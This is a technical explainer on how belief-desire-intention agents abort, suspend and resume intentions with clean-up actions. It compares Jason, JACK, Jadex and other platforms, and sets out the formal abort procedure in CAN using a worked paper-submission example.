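# Aborting and suspending intentions with clean-up actions in BDI agents

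## Goals, plans and intentions, and the ways a task can end unfinished

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are computer programs that pursue goals by choosing and running stored plans. An agent's beliefs are the statements about the world that it currently treats as true. Its desires, or goals, are the states of affairs it should bring about. Its intentions are the goals it has started on, together with the partly executed plans it is running for them. According to *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), the idea came from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who described people as planning agents, and Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff later gave it a formal logic. *BDI Agent Architectures* (de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, 2020) notes that much of the research on symbolic models of agency still rests on the BDI model.

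A BDI agent acts on the world while it is still carrying out its plans, so it may have sent a request or reserved a room before it learns that the goal is no longer worth pursuing. Stopping does not undo these actions. Designers of BDI languages therefore have to decide what an agent should do when it stops a task, which depends on why it stopped and whether the task will be needed again.

### The execution cycle

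*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) formally models a plan as a triple $\pi = (\tau, \gamma, \beta)$. The trigger $\tau$ is the event that makes the plan worth considering, such as the arrival of a new goal. The context condition $\gamma$ must be true when the agent chooses the plan. The body $\beta$ is a list of steps, each of which is either an action or a subgoal to achieve. The agent keeps its plans in a plan library, which amounts to its know-how.

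The agent uses its plan library in a loop, which *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2026) gives as an algorithm. The agent first updates its beliefs from its sensors, adding what is new and deleting what no longer holds, and records each change as an event. New goals also count as events. To deliberate, it picks an event, finds the plans whose trigger matches, discards those whose context condition is false, and commits to one of the rest. If the event is a goal from outside, the chosen plan starts a new intention. If it is a subgoal from a running plan, the chosen plan goes on top of the intention that the subgoal belongs to. Finally, the agent selects one intention and carries out its next action. The loop then repeats.

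Because the loop takes one action at a time, an agent can have several intentions in progress at different points, and the world can change between any two actions. During deliberation, the agent may also decide to abandon, pause or resume a task.

### A paper submission as a goal-plan tree

A single worked example runs through much of the formal work on stopping. Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2007), in *Aborting Tasks in BDI Agents*, introduced it, and the same four researchers reworked it in a longer article, Harland, Morley and colleagues (2015), *Aborting, suspending, and resuming goals and plans in BDI agents*. Alice, a fictional office worker, wants to submit a paper to a conference. An assistant agent helps her. The authors have in mind something like CALO, a research project from which Apple's Siri evolved. In the later version the agent's work looks like this partway through:

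```
GOAL  support the paper submission
  PLAN  submission plan
    allocate a paper number ................. done
    track Alice's work on the abstract ...... done
    in parallel:
      GOAL  obtain clearance to publish ..... running
        PLAN A  send request to manager,
                wait for reply,
                check that it is positive
        PLAN B  register a clearance form
                (senior staff only)
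      GOAL  track the writing of the paper .. running
    submit the paper ........................ not started
```

A goal-plan tree has alternating levels of goals and plans. A goal succeeds if any one of the plans beneath it succeeds, but a plan succeeds only if all of its subgoals do.

Bordini and colleagues model an intention as a stack, with each plan on top of the plan that called it. A stack is enough as long as a plan works on one subgoal at a time. When clearance and writing run in parallel, the intention splits into two branches, and stopping the submission leaves both half-finished.

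Harland and colleagues write the example in CAN, a small formal language that abstracts from particular BDI platforms. A goal there has the form $\mathrm{Goal}(\varphi_s, \varphi_f, P)$, where $\varphi_s$ is the condition for success, $\varphi_f$ the condition for giving up, and $P$ the program that pursues the goal. With plan A as its program, the clearance goal becomes

$$\mathrm{Goal}(\mathit{positive},\ \mathit{negative},\ \mathit{scr};\ \mathit{responded}::\mathrm{nil};\ ?\mathit{positive};\ +\mathit{clear}).$$

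The goal succeeds once the agent believes the reply was positive, and fails once the agent believes it was negative. The program sends the clearance request ($\mathit{scr}$), waits for a reply, tests whether the reply is positive, and records that the paper is clear. If the program ends while neither condition holds, the rules of CAN start it again, because goals in this language persist until they succeed or fail.

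A plan's context condition has to be true only when the agent chooses the plan. Plans also have an in-condition, which has to stay true for as long as the plan runs. In the 2015 design, the agent aborts the plan when its in-condition becomes false.

### Failure, drop, abort, suspend, resume

Failure means that a task ends because a step could not be done. If the mail server rejects the clearance request, for example, plan A fails because it needs all its steps. The clearance goal needs only one working plan, so the agent looks for another whose context condition holds. If it finds one, the failure does not spread beyond plan A. If it finds none, the clearance goal fails, then the submission plan, then the submission goal. A refusal from the manager is more final, at least as the goal is defined in the paper, because it makes $\mathit{negative}$ true and the clearance goal fails without the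 agent trying plan B.

To drop a task is to halt it and do nothing further about it. If the agent drops the submission, the manager still has a request to consider and the company's registry still lists a live paper number. Dropping is still appropriate in some cases. Bordini and colleagues have the agent check on every cycle whether a goal's condition already holds, starting at the bottom of the stack, because removing a goal there also removes every plan above it and saves needless work. Harland and colleagues accept a drop when a goal has succeeded or become irrelevant, or when an emergency requires an urgent response. They add that abandoning a plan after its goal has succeeded is generally harmless, though they leave open when an abort would be better.

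Aborting a task means halting it for good after running any clean-up attached to it. For example, when Alice learns that she cannot travel to the conference, she tells the agent to abort the submission. The agent cancels the request to her manager and notifies the registry that the paper number is obsolete. By these definitions, a drop is an abort with no clean-up. Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues point out in *Operational Behaviour for Executing, Suspending, and Aborting Goals in BDI Agent Systems* that dropping and aborting are also the same for a goal the agent has not yet begun to work on, since there is no running plan to clean up after.

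Suspending a task means halting it so that it can continue later, and resuming it means restarting it. Either step can involve clean-up or preparation. When something more urgent comes up, Alice puts the paper on hold. The agent then withdraws the clearance request, because company policy reserves clearance for work in progress, but it keeps the paper number. When she returns to the paper, the agent sends a new request. The clean-up for a half-finished tree therefore depends on whether the halt is permanent.

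This example is constructed. Harland and colleagues ran it in Orpheus, a prototype of about 1,100 lines of Prolog, as a demonstration and did not prove any properties of the method. The runs also don't fully match the specification. The specification gives the submission plan no clean-up on suspension, but the printed trace of the suspension shows the paper number being cancelled. Resuming the clearance plan is supposed to send the request again, but in the trace the plan restarts without sending it. These mismatches don't invalidate the definitions, but the traces are weak evidence that the implementation does what the definitions require.

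### Why failure goes up and an abort goes down

In 2007, Thangarajah and colleagues distinguished failed tasks from aborted ones by ability and need. When a task fails, the agent was unable to do it but still needs it done, so trying again is often sensible. There is no reason to retry an aborted task, because the agent no longer needs it done, whether or not it is able to do it.

A failure travels up the tree because actions are at the bottom and whatever depends on them is above. The agent wants clearance only because it wants to submit the paper, so if Alice gives up the submission, everything beneath that goal loses its purpose, and nothing above it has to change. An abort can therefore start at any level and travel down from there, although the clean-up runs from the lowest tasks upwards. A suspension also travels down.

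When a plan has parallel branches, a failure in one can require aborting the other. Suppose Alice finds a fatal flaw in her results while the agent waits for clearance. The writing goal fails, and the failure passes up to the submission plan, which can no longer succeed. Clearance is no longer needed, so that branch should be aborted. The 2007 semantics includes this rule. The 2015 article lists it as future work because the failed or aborted task may have a fallback within its own branch, and stopping the other branch would then be premature. According to the 2007 paper, many BDI systems of the time commonly either let the other branch run to completion or dropped it outright.

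### Aborting a plan and aborting a goal

When an agent aborts a goal, it stops every plan that serves the goal and tries no others. When it aborts only a plan, it keeps the goal and may choose another plan for it. Aborting a plan has the same effect on its goal as the plan failing.

In the 2015 article, Alice is promoted while the clearance request is pending, and people of her new rank no longer need their manager's approval. Her promotion makes plan A's in-condition false, so the agent aborts the plan and cancels the request. The clearance goal remains, and plan B, which consists only of registering a form, now applies. Tracking of the paper continues unaffected. In the 2007 version, a change of company policy gives Alice clearance automatically, so the goal is already achieved and the agent only has to abort the plan still in progress.

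### Reasons for stopping

The 2007 paper describes three situations that call for an abort. Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2008), in *Suspending and Resuming Tasks in BDI Agents*, add a longer list of reasons to suspend, and illustrate it with two other errands for Alice, buying a laptop and booking conference travel. Between them they cover most of the ground:

| What has happened | Alice's case | What the agent may do |
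| --- | --- | --- |
| Two tasks compete for a resource | One account cannot pay for both the laptop and the trip | Suspend the less important purchase |
| One task would spoil the conditions of another | Company rules forbid a second travel authorisation while one is pending | Hold one task until the other has passed the conflicting steps |
| Two tasks share a step | Both end with an invoice to the same office | Hold one until the other catches up, then do the step once |
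| A condition no longer holds | The government warns against travel | Suspend the trip until travel is safe |
| No plan currently applies | The only officer who can authorise the trip is on holiday | Suspend the goal instead of failing it |
| Priorities change | A new laptop model is about to appear | Suspend the purchase while Alice looks into it |
| Someone else asks | Alice tells the agent to stop arranging travel | Suspend, if that person has the authority |
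| The outside world settles the matter | New policy grants clearance automatically | Abort the clearance plan |
| A parallel branch fails | Alice finds the flaw in her results | Abort the clearance goal |

The shared invoice is the only case where nothing has gone wrong, and the agent pauses only to save effort. The two papers treat the competition for money differently. In the 2007 paper, the laptop matters more, and the agent may abort the paper submission or at least suspend it. In the 2008 paper, the trip matters more, and the agent may abort the laptop purchase, or suspend it if more money is likely to arrive soon. The choice between aborting and suspending depends largely on whether the agent expects the obstacle to pass.

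Outside events can also make physical agents stop a task. In the workshop paper on goal states, a rescue robot interrupts its search to help another robot carry a survivor, then hears on the way that the survivor has already reached the base. It abandons the trip and resumes its search. An agent needs both operations because, as in this example, it may have to suspend one task and abort another within a few minutes.

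These papers list situations in which stopping could be rational, but none gives a rule for when to stop. The 2008 paper names considerations that should affect the decision: a goal's priority and deadline, the effort already spent, the likely cost of finishing, and what else depends on it. Cancelling a flight, for instance, may also ruin the conference trip it was booked for or break a promise to another agent. The papers focus on what happens after the decision is made. They also concentrate on achievement goals, which end when a particular state is reached. A goal such as keeping a robot's battery charged never ends that way, and the 2015 article leaves the suspension of such goals for later work.

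### Why the agent cannot simply undo its steps

An offline planner can remove a step from its plan without consequence because it has not acted yet. A BDI agent has usually already carried the step out. Alice's manager may have read the clearance request and spent an hour on it, and cancelling the request will not recover that time. The cancellation is a second message and does not remove the first. Thangarajah and colleagues noted in 2007 that an agent's actions change the state of the world, that many of their effects cannot simply be reversed, and that trying to reverse them may do further harm. Even when reversal is possible, it may be the wrong thing to do. A registry that has issued a paper number probably wants to record that the number is no longer valid, since erasing it could leave other people's files referring to a number that has no record.

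Harland and colleagues treat each basic action as indivisible, so an agent that decides to stop in the middle of one finishes it first. Clean-up may then have to deal with one more effect than there was when the agent decided to stop.

The agent's remaining option is to take new actions that leave matters in an acceptable state and, where possible, recover resources. Such an action is a compensation if it makes up for the effect of an earlier one without restoring the exact earlier state. Some tasks need no such actions. The subgoals that only track Alice's progress on the abstract and the paper don't affect anyone else, so in the 2007 paper the agent simply drops them.

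Researchers have proposed four ways to organise clean-up. The simplest is to drop the task and leave the programmer to write any clean-up by hand wherever it seems necessary. Thangarajah, Harland and their co-authors attach a clean-up procedure to each plan, which the agent runs when it aborts or suspends that plan. A third approach gives the agent clean-up goals, which are states to restore, and uses a log of its past actions to decide which goals to pursue. The fourth borrows compensation from database transactions and pairs each step of a long job with an action that makes up for it.

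## Dropping the task and leaving clean-up to the programmer

Most BDI platforms take the simplest of these approaches. The interpreter, the program that runs the agent's plans, removes the intention, and the programmer must write any clean-up as an ordinary plan and make sure something triggers it. The best documented example is Jason, a Java-based interpreter for an extended version of AgentSpeak, a BDI language that Rao introduced in 1996.

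### How Jason removes an intention

A plan in Jason has the form `trigger : context <- body.` The trigger `+!g` means that goal `g` has been added, and `!g` inside a body adds `g` as a subgoal. A body can also contain internal actions, which start with a dot and run inside the agent instead of in the outside world. Some change the agent's goals and intentions.

*Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak* (Bordini and Hübner, 2010) gave these commands formal rules. It models an agent with a set $I$ of intentions that are ready to run, a set $E$ of events and a set $A$ of actions in progress. An intention that needs a plan for its next subgoal waits in $E$, attached to the event, and one that needs the result of an action waits in $A$, attached to the action. A command that stops an intention therefore has to search all three sets.

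The search uses a function that collects the goals in an intention's stack. Write $i[p]$ for the intention $i$ with plan $p$ on top. Then

$$\mathrm{agls}(i[p]) = \begin{cases} \{g\} \cup \mathrm{agls}(i) & \text{if the trigger of } p \text{ is } {+!g} \\ \mathrm{agls}(i) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The command `.drop_intention(G)` removes every intention $j$ for which $G \in \mathrm{agls}(j)$, whichever set $j$ is in. In Bordini and Hübner's account, the interpreter raises no failure event when this happens, and Jason's current reference page for the command, *Class drop_intention*, confirms that it produces no event.

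The command removes the whole stack, not just the part that serves $G$. If Alice's agent runs `.drop_intention(clearance(P))`, it also drops the submission plan that started the clearance goal. The command can remove too little when a plan starts a goal with `!!` instead of `!`, because Jason pursues that goal as a separate intention. If the submission plan started clearance with `!!`, dropping the submission would leave the clearance plan running, because the submission goal is not in that plan's stack.

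Jason has other commands for stopping a goal, and they treat the stack differently:

| Command | What happens to an intention that is pursuing G | Event raised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `.drop_intention(G)` | The interpreter removes the whole intention | None |
| `.drop_desire(G)` | The same, and it also deletes requests for G that have no plan yet | None |
| `.succeed_goal(G)` | It removes the plans working on G, and the plan beneath carries on after G | No failure event |
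| `.fail_goal(G)` | It stops the plans working on G and treats the attempt as failed | A goal-deletion event |
| `.suspend(G)` | The intention stays but does not run | A goal-state event, "suspended" |
| `.resume(G)` | The intention can run again | A goal-state event, "resumed" |

The rule for `.succeed_goal` replaces one stack with another:

$$j'\,[\,te : ct \leftarrow\ !G;\ h\,]\,j'' \quad\longrightarrow\quad j'\,[\,te : ct \leftarrow h\,]$$

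Here $j''$ is everything the agent was running to achieve $G$, and $h$ is the rest of the calling plan after $G$. Suppose a new company policy gives Alice clearance automatically. `.succeed_goal(clearance(P))` discards the plan that was waiting for her manager's reply, and the submission plan moves on to its next step. The manager still has the request because nothing has withdrawn it.

### Goal deletion as a clean-up plan

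The one place where Jason's interpreter starts clean-up by itself is after a failure. AgentSpeak always allowed plans with the trigger `-!g`, the deletion of a goal, but Rao never defined what they meant. In 2006, Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, described how Jason uses them, and called them clean-up plans. A plan for `+!g` can fail because the agent has no usable plan for one of its subgoals, because a test of the agent's beliefs comes out false, or because an action does not work. The interpreter then takes the following steps:

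1. It suspends the intention and posts the event `-!g` with the intention attached.
2. It looks for a plan that has the trigger `-!g` and a true context condition, and puts that plan on top of the failed one.
3. When the clean-up plan finishes, it removes both plans and continues with the plan beneath.

The failed plan stays in the stack during clean-up so that the programmer can inspect it. Jason also labels the event with the kind of error, the step that failed and its line in the source file.

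Step 3 is easy to get wrong. Nebel, Becker-Asano and Wölfl (2014) warn in their lecture slides *Multiagent Systems* that if the clean-up plan ends normally, the intention continues as if the agent had achieved the goal. For example, if a clean-up plan for clearance cancels the request and then ends normally, the submission plan goes on to submit a paper that nobody has cleared. To prevent this, the clean-up plan has to end by retrying the goal or deliberately failing.

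The treatment of a missing or failed clean-up plan has changed. Under the 2010 rules, the interpreter discards the whole intention in both cases. According to the FAQ for Jason, a goal with no clean-up plan now passes its failure to the goal beneath it in the stack, which is the goal above it in the goal-plan tree. Since version 2.5 (2020), the same happens when a clean-up plan fails. The interpreter discards the intention only if it finds no clean-up plan further down the stack. The account by Harland and colleagues, in which only the failed clean-up plan and its parent goal are dropped, is therefore out of date.

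The FAQ also explains why Jason does not just try the next plan on a list. Some platforms record all the applicable plans when the goal arrives and try the next one each time a plan fails. That saves checking, but a plan's context condition may no longer hold by the time the agent reaches it. Jason checks all the plans again if the clean-up plan retries the goal. The clean-up plan can also first return the world to a state for which a plan exists. Jason's approach requires more checking, and the programmer has to keep a record of plans already tried if the agent should not repeat them.

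### The paper submission in Jason

This sketch of Alice's example is based on the documented behaviour of current versions. It leaves out the tracking of her writing, so the intention is a single stack.

```
// the work
+!submission(P)
   <- allocate_number(P);
      !clearance(P);
      submit(P).

+!clearance(P) : senior
   <- register_form(P).
+!clearance(P)
   <- send_request(P);
      .wait(response(P,_));
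      ?response(P,positive).

// the clean-up
-!clearance(P)[error(action_failed)]
   <- .fail.                 // no request went out
-!clearance(P)
   <- cancel_request(P);
      .fail.                 // pass the failure on
-!submission(P)
   <- cancel_number(P).

// the abort
+cannot_travel(P) : .intend(clearance(P))
   <- .fail_goal(clearance(P)).
+cannot_travel(P) : .intend(submission(P))
   <- .fail_goal(submission(P)).
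```

When Alice reports that she cannot travel, the agent gains the belief `cannot_travel(P)`, which triggers one of the last two plans. If the agent is waiting for clearance, it forces the clearance goal to fail. That goal's clean-up plan cancels the request and then deliberately fails, so the failure passes to the submission goal, whose own clean-up plan cancels the paper number. Harland and colleagues want an abort to perform these actions in this order.

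Failure travels up the tree, so the abort has to target the lowest goal in progress. If the agent called `.fail_goal(submission(P))` while it was waiting for clearance, Jason would raise only `-!submission(P)`. The clearance plan would stay in the stack without running until the interpreter removed it, and the request would remain in place. With more levels in the tree, the programmer would need to write a case for each level or code that inspects the stack.

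The sketch also depends on which account of `.fail_goal` is correct. In the 2006 and 2010 papers, forcing $G$ to fail raises the deletion event for the goal whose plan asked for $G$. Forcing clearance to fail would then trigger `-!submission(P)` and skip the cancellation of the request. The 2010 rule as printed also doesn't cover a goal at the bottom of a stack, which no plan asked for. In Jason's current reference page, *Class fail_goal*, the event is `-!G` itself. A programmer who learned the command from the papers would put the clean-up in the wrong place.

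Forced and genuine failures trigger the same clean-up plans, which causes further trouble. If Alice's manager refuses clearance, the test in the last line of the clearance plan fails and the agent sends a cancellation for a request the manager has already decided. Adding the context condition `not response(P,_)` would prevent this, but a second plan would then be needed for the case where the manager has responded. Similarly, `-!submission(P)` cancels a paper number even if the agent failed to get one. These problems are not difficult to fix, but the programmer has to think of each fix.

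### Suspension in Jason

The command `.suspend(G)` pauses all intentions pursuing $G$ until the agent calls `.resume(G)`, as Jason's *Class suspend* and *Class resume* describe. Neither command runs any clean-up, but both generate goal-state events, which have existed since version 1.3.3 in 2010, according to the release notes of Jason (2024). A plan with the trigger `^!submission(P)[state(suspended)]` can therefore withdraw the clearance request when the agent puts the paper on hold, and a plan for the resumed state can send it again.

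A goal also counts as suspended when its plan calls `.wait` or waits for an action to finish, so a clean-up plan has to check the reason that comes with the suspension event. Otherwise the agent might withdraw the request just because it had started waiting for the answer.

The 2010 release lists the goal states as started, finished, failed, suspended and resumed, with none for a dropped goal. The developers revised the list in 2020, but the reference page for `.drop_intention` still describes the action as producing no event.

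### The other platforms

Harland and colleagues compared Jason with five other platforms in their 2015 article. JACK, a Java-based commercial platform, attaches a failure-method to each plan, and the agent runs it when that plan fails. Jason attaches clean-up to the goal instead. In Alice's case, the JACK plan that sends a request to her manager would have a failure-method that cancels the request, and the plan that registers a form would have none. In Jason, both plans share `-!clearance`, so the clean-up plan has to determine which of them was running.

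Jadex, also based on Java, gives each plan three methods that a programmer can override, one each for when the plan passes, when it fails and when the agent aborts it. A goal that fails throws a Java exception, which the programmer can catch in order to try again, for example.

GOAL agents have less to clean up when they drop a goal, at least internally. According to *Programming Rational Agents in GOAL*, a goal specifies a state of the environment but no procedure for reaching it, and agents drop a goal only once they have achieved it. If a programmer makes an agent drop a goal early, the goal has no plan to which a clean-up procedure could be attached.

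In GORITE, the programmer's Java code returns a goal's state as a value, such as passed, failed, stopped, blocked or cancelled. Blocked corresponds to suspended, and cancelled to aborted. Harland and colleagues note that this gives the programmer control but has no formal theory behind it.

SPARK, like JACK, has failure-methods. It also has meta-level procedures, which are procedures about how the agent runs its other procedures. A programmer can use them to change what the agent does when a goal, plan or failure-method fails.

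The comparison table in the 2015 article credits all six platforms with being able to drop, fail and abort a goal. They differ in the clean-up that goes with these operations:

| Platform | Failure-method | Abort-method | Suspend and resume | What the text or other documentation adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GOAL | No | No | No | The article's introduction credits GOAL with dropping but not aborting |
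| GORITE | No | No | Yes, without methods | "Cancelled" is a state that the code sets |
| JACK | Yes | No | No | The method belongs to a plan |
| Jason | Yes | No | Yes, without methods | Clean-up belongs to a goal, and goal-state events can trigger clean-up on suspension |
| Jadex | No | No | Yes, without methods | The article's text describes failed and aborted hooks on plans |
| SPARK | Yes | Yes | No | The 2007 paper presents the abort-method as its own addition to plans of the kind SPARK uses |

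The table's Jadex row contradicts the article's text and understates what Jadex offers for plans. The text describes a Java method that the agent calls when it aborts a plan and that a programmer can fill with clean-up, which is effectively an abort-method. The article does not explain the discrepancy. Its introduction also puts Jadex among the platforms where aborting a goal amounts to dropping it, which would make sense if the Java method is empty by default. But abort-methods are optional in the article's own design too, so an empty default is no reason to deny that Jadex has one. The current goal interface in Jadex has a `drop()` operation that takes no arguments, and "dropped" is one of a goal's lifecycle states. Any clean-up therefore has to come from the plan, as the article's text says.

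The SPARK row is less clear. Thangarajah and colleagues wrote in 2007 that plans in systems such as JACK and SPARK commonly have a failure-method, and "to this, we add the abort-method". Later in the paper, however, they mention meta-level procedures for a failed abort-method in systems such as SPARK. The paper came partly from SRI International, and they may have meant an extended version of SPARK.

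The "yes" for Jason under abort needs qualifying because, according to the article's text, Jason has no abort as such and only forces a goal to fail. The same passage describes the programmer as writing the clean-up code and invoking it by hand. This is true for `.drop_intention`, but with `.fail_goal` the programmer only writes the clean-up plan, which the action triggers through an event.

### The case for simple dropping

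The strongest argument for dropping is that it makes the agent's next step predictable. `.drop_intention(G)` removes every intention that contains $G$ and leaves the others unchanged. Bordini and Hübner remark that their rules make it easy to prove that if an agent drops the desire for $G$ and checks for it in the next cycle, it will find that it no longer desires $G$. They do not print the proof, but the idea is that the command deletes $G$ from the same sets that the check searches. An abort with clean-up offers no such guarantee, because the clean-up can be any program, including one that adopts new goals, and the agent is still working on the task's behalf until the clean-up ends.

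Dropping a task also stops it immediately, which is usually what a person wants when they tell an agent to stop. The drop takes effect within one pass through the agent's loop, however deep the stack is. No clean-up procedure can hang, fail halfway or compete with more urgent work for the agent's time. Afterwards, the agent acts only on its ordinary, visible plans, and the log will not show it sending messages for a task that was supposed to be over.

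Dropping the task also lets the programmer, who knows the application, choose the clean-up and judge which tasks need none. Jason's developers could add their clean-up plans without adding syntax to AgentSpeak, because these are ordinary plans that the same interpreter selects and runs and the same tools can inspect.

Simplicity is a questionable reason for leaving clean-up to the programmer. Harland and colleagues translate their abort-methods into ordinary plans in the original language, with one small extension for waiting, so clean-up on abort need not make the interpreter much larger. Predictability and speed are better reasons. They matter most when the agent's unfinished work is harmless or its next action might cause harm.

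### What it costs when the drop comes from outside

The trouble starts when one part of a program drops an intention that belongs to another. Lecture slides from Mines Saint-Étienne show the usual pattern. An agent called Bob keeps saying hello while he believes that he is happy, and the loss of that belief triggers a plan that drops the intention. Nothing is left over when Bob stops greeting people. The same pattern in Alice's agent would look like this:

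```
-funded(P)
   <- .drop_intention(submission(P)).
```

When the funding is lost, the agent drops the submission goal and all of its subgoals. The clean-up plans `-!clearance` and `-!submission` are in the plan library, but they don't run because nothing has failed. The request and the paper number remain in place. If the manager replies a week later, the agent records the reply as a new belief but ignores it because it has no plan for that event. Testing the clean-up plans by making the mail server reject a request would not reveal this problem, because the plans do run when a request fails.

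The obvious repair is to put the clean-up next to the drop:

```
-funded(P)
   <- .drop_intention(submission(P));
      if (requested(P)) { cancel_request(P) }
      if (numbered(P))  { cancel_number(P) }.
```

The submission and clearance plans have to record the beliefs `requested` and `numbered` as they run, because after the drop there is no stack left to inspect. The drop has to come first. Otherwise, the submission could continue between the cancellations and submit the paper. The plan about funding now contains details of how a submission works, and every other plan that might drop the submission needs the same lines. A programmer who adds a step to the submission has to find all of these plans.

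Calling `.fail_goal` everywhere instead of `.drop_intention` avoids the repetition, but the programmer must choose the right goal to fail each time. Also, if a clean-up plan ends by trying the goal again, the agent will retry it, which is sensible after a failed action but not after a loss of funding.

The repaired version can still fail if the funding disappears while `send_request(P)` is in progress. The clearance intention is then in the set $A$, waiting for the result, and the drop removes it. The rule does not stop an action that the agent has already started, so the request may still reach the manager. If the clearance plan records `requested(P)` after sending, the agent drops the plan before recording the belief and skips the cancellation. If the plan records the belief before sending, the agent may cancel a request that never arrived.

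## Clean-up procedures attached to plans

In Jason, any plan that drops the submission also has to cancel the clearance request and the paper number, so every such plan must contain details of how a submission works. In 2007, Thangarajah and colleagues proposed keeping those details in the submission's own plans. A plan can include an abort-method, a program that the agent runs when it aborts the plan. Other parts of the agent then only have to name the task they want to stop, and the agent works out which abort-methods to run and in what order.

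### The abort procedure

The procedure has a part for plans and a part for goals, and each part calls the other. To abort a plan, the agent:

1. aborts each of the plan's active children, which are the subgoals that the plan started and that are still in progress;
2. waits until no child is active, then runs the plan's abort-method;
3. reports a failure of the plan to its parent goal.

To abort a goal, the agent:

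1. aborts the plan that is working on the goal, if there is one;
2. waits until nothing beneath the goal is active, then drops the goal;
3. tries no other plan for the goal.

A parent plan waits for its child to clean up before it cleans up itself, so everything the parent set up is still in place during the child's clean-up. Suppose Alice's company files clearance requests under the paper number. The agent can quote the number when it withdraws the request because it has not yet cancelled the number.

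The report of failure lets the agent try another plan when it has aborted only the plan. If it is aborting the goal itself, the last step of the goal procedure prevents it from trying another plan.

An abort-method is optional. If a plan has none, the agent still aborts the plan's children but does nothing further for the plan itself. The method can be any program and can adopt its own goals, for which the agent chooses plans as usual. An agent could therefore withdraw a request by email or by phone, depending on which is possible at the time. The abort procedure assumes that abort-methods always finish and never fail.

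In the 2007 paper, Alice's two main plans have these methods:

| Plan | If the plan fails | If the agent aborts the plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Submission | Cancel the paper number | Cancel the paper number |
| Clearance, by asking the manager | Nothing | Cancel the request |

The submission plan's abort-method has no steps for clearance, because the clearance plan has its own abort-method. The submission plan's abort-method must cancel the paper number, because an abort reaches only active children and the subgoal that obtained the number has already finished.

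Separating failure from abort removes one of the problems in the Jason version. If the manager refuses clearance, the plan fails and its empty failure-method sends nothing, whereas the Jason clean-up plan would cancel a request the manager had already decided.

### Why plans carry the methods

Clean-up could instead belong to single actions, so that the action of sending a request would carry its own cancellation. Thangarajah and colleagues give three reasons for choosing plans:

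- Methods on every action would cost the agent more overhead.
- Programmers design a plan as one cohesive unit, and BDI agents deliberate about whole plans.
- Existing systems already attach their failure-methods to plans.

Harland and colleagues repeat these reasons in 2015. Neither paper measures the overhead, and the third reason is mostly about compatibility with existing platforms. The second is more about getting the clean-up right, because the person who writes a plan knows which of its effects belong together. If a plan sends the same request to three people in one office, a single message may be enough to withdraw it, but a method on each action would send three.

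Goals need no clean-up methods of their own, because the agent always pursues a goal through some plan, and that plan determines what there is to clean up. For example, if Alice is senior enough to register a form herself, there is no request to cancel.

The drawback is that a plan's abort-method has to check how far the plan got. If Alice calls off the submission after the agent has started the clearance plan but before it has sent the request, the abort-method still runs, and the manager gets a cancellation for a request she never received. Both papers leave it to the programmer to write a method that allows for where the plan stopped. In practice, the method would have to test a belief that the plan records as it runs, much like `requested(P)` in Jason.

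### The parts of CAN that an abort needs

To make the procedure precise, the 2007 paper defines it in CAN, the formal language in which the clearance goal appeared earlier. Winikoff, Padgham, Harland and Thangarajah introduced the language in 2002. Two later versions added planning and changed how agents adopt and drop goals. The second of these is CANPLAN2, which Sardina and Padgham, in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (2007), developed. Aborting needs only a few of CAN's constructs:

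| Notation | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| $+b$, $-b$ | Add or delete the belief $b$ |
| $?\varphi$ | Test whether $\varphi$ holds, and fail if it does not |
| $!e$ | Post the event $e$, for which the agent then chooses a plan |
| $P_1;P_2$ | Run $P_1$, then $P_2$ |
| $P_1 \parallel P_2$ | Run both, with their steps interleaved |
| $P_1 \triangleright P_2$ | Run $P_1$, and run $P_2$ only if $P_1$ fails ("try-else") |
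| $\varphi : P$ | Run $P$ if $\varphi$ holds, otherwise fail |
| $\varphi :: P$ | Wait until $\varphi$ holds, then run $P$ |
| $\mathrm{Goal}(\varphi_s, \varphi_f, P)$ | Pursue $P$ until $\varphi_s$ or $\varphi_f$ holds |

Rules define a program's meaning by specifying how it changes, one step at a time, given the agent's current beliefs. For an event, the rules collect the relevant plans, select one whose context condition holds, and keep the others as the "else" part of a try-else, so that a CAN agent can try another plan after a failure. A plan's program therefore only needs to fail to report the plan's failure to its parent goal.

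The $\mathrm{Goal}$ construct makes interruption possible. Once the agent believes $\varphi_s$, the rules replace the whole construct with a success, and once it believes $\varphi_f$, they replace it with a failure. Both replacements remove $P$, whatever step it had reached. The translation uses them to stop plans, but delays the replacement until everything further down has finished cleaning up.

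### Translating an abort into ordinary CAN

The programmer writes clean-up with one new construct. $\mathrm{FAb}(P, P_F, P_A)$ runs the program $P$, with $P_F$ as its failure-method and $P_A$ as its abort-method. The clearance plan becomes

$$\mathit{clearance} : \mathit{true} \leftarrow \mathrm{FAb}(\,!\mathit{send};\ !\mathit{wait}(r);\ ?r = \mathit{yes},\ \ \mathrm{nil},\ \ !\mathit{cancel}\,)$$

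where $\mathrm{nil}$ is the empty program. The interpreter never has to run an $\mathrm{FAb}$. Before the agent starts, a translator rewrites each one into the constructs in the table, in the way that a macro expands into ordinary code.

The main difficulty is that a running CAN program has no record of its position in the goal-plan tree, so it can't identify its child tasks. The translation gives every running $\mathrm{FAb}$ an identifier that records its ancestry. In the dotted notation of the 2015 article, the submission plan might be $1$, a task started inside it $2.1$, and a task inside that one $4.2.1$. Removing numbers one at a time from the left gives the identifiers of the task's ancestors. The translation also adds the identifier as an extra parameter to every event, so that a plan the agent chooses at run time receives the identifier of the task that triggered it.

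Three kinds of belief keep track of these tasks. The belief $a(w)$ means that task $w$ is active, $f(w)$ that its program has failed, and $\mathit{abort}(w)$ that the agent has decided to abort it. Three further predicates follow from them:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathit{nac}(w) &: \text{no descendant of } w \text{ is active}\\
\mathit{sa}(w) &: \mathit{abort}(u) \text{ holds for } u = w \text{ or for some ancestor } u \text{ of } w\\
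\mathit{san}(w) &: \mathit{sa}(w) \land \mathit{nac}(w)
\end{aligned}
$$

The names stand for "no active children", "should abort" and "should abort now". When the agent aborts the submission, $\mathit{sa}$ immediately becomes true for everything in progress beneath it. At first, $\mathit{san}$ is true only for the lowest tasks. It becomes true for a parent when its last active descendant has finished, so parents wait for their descendants.

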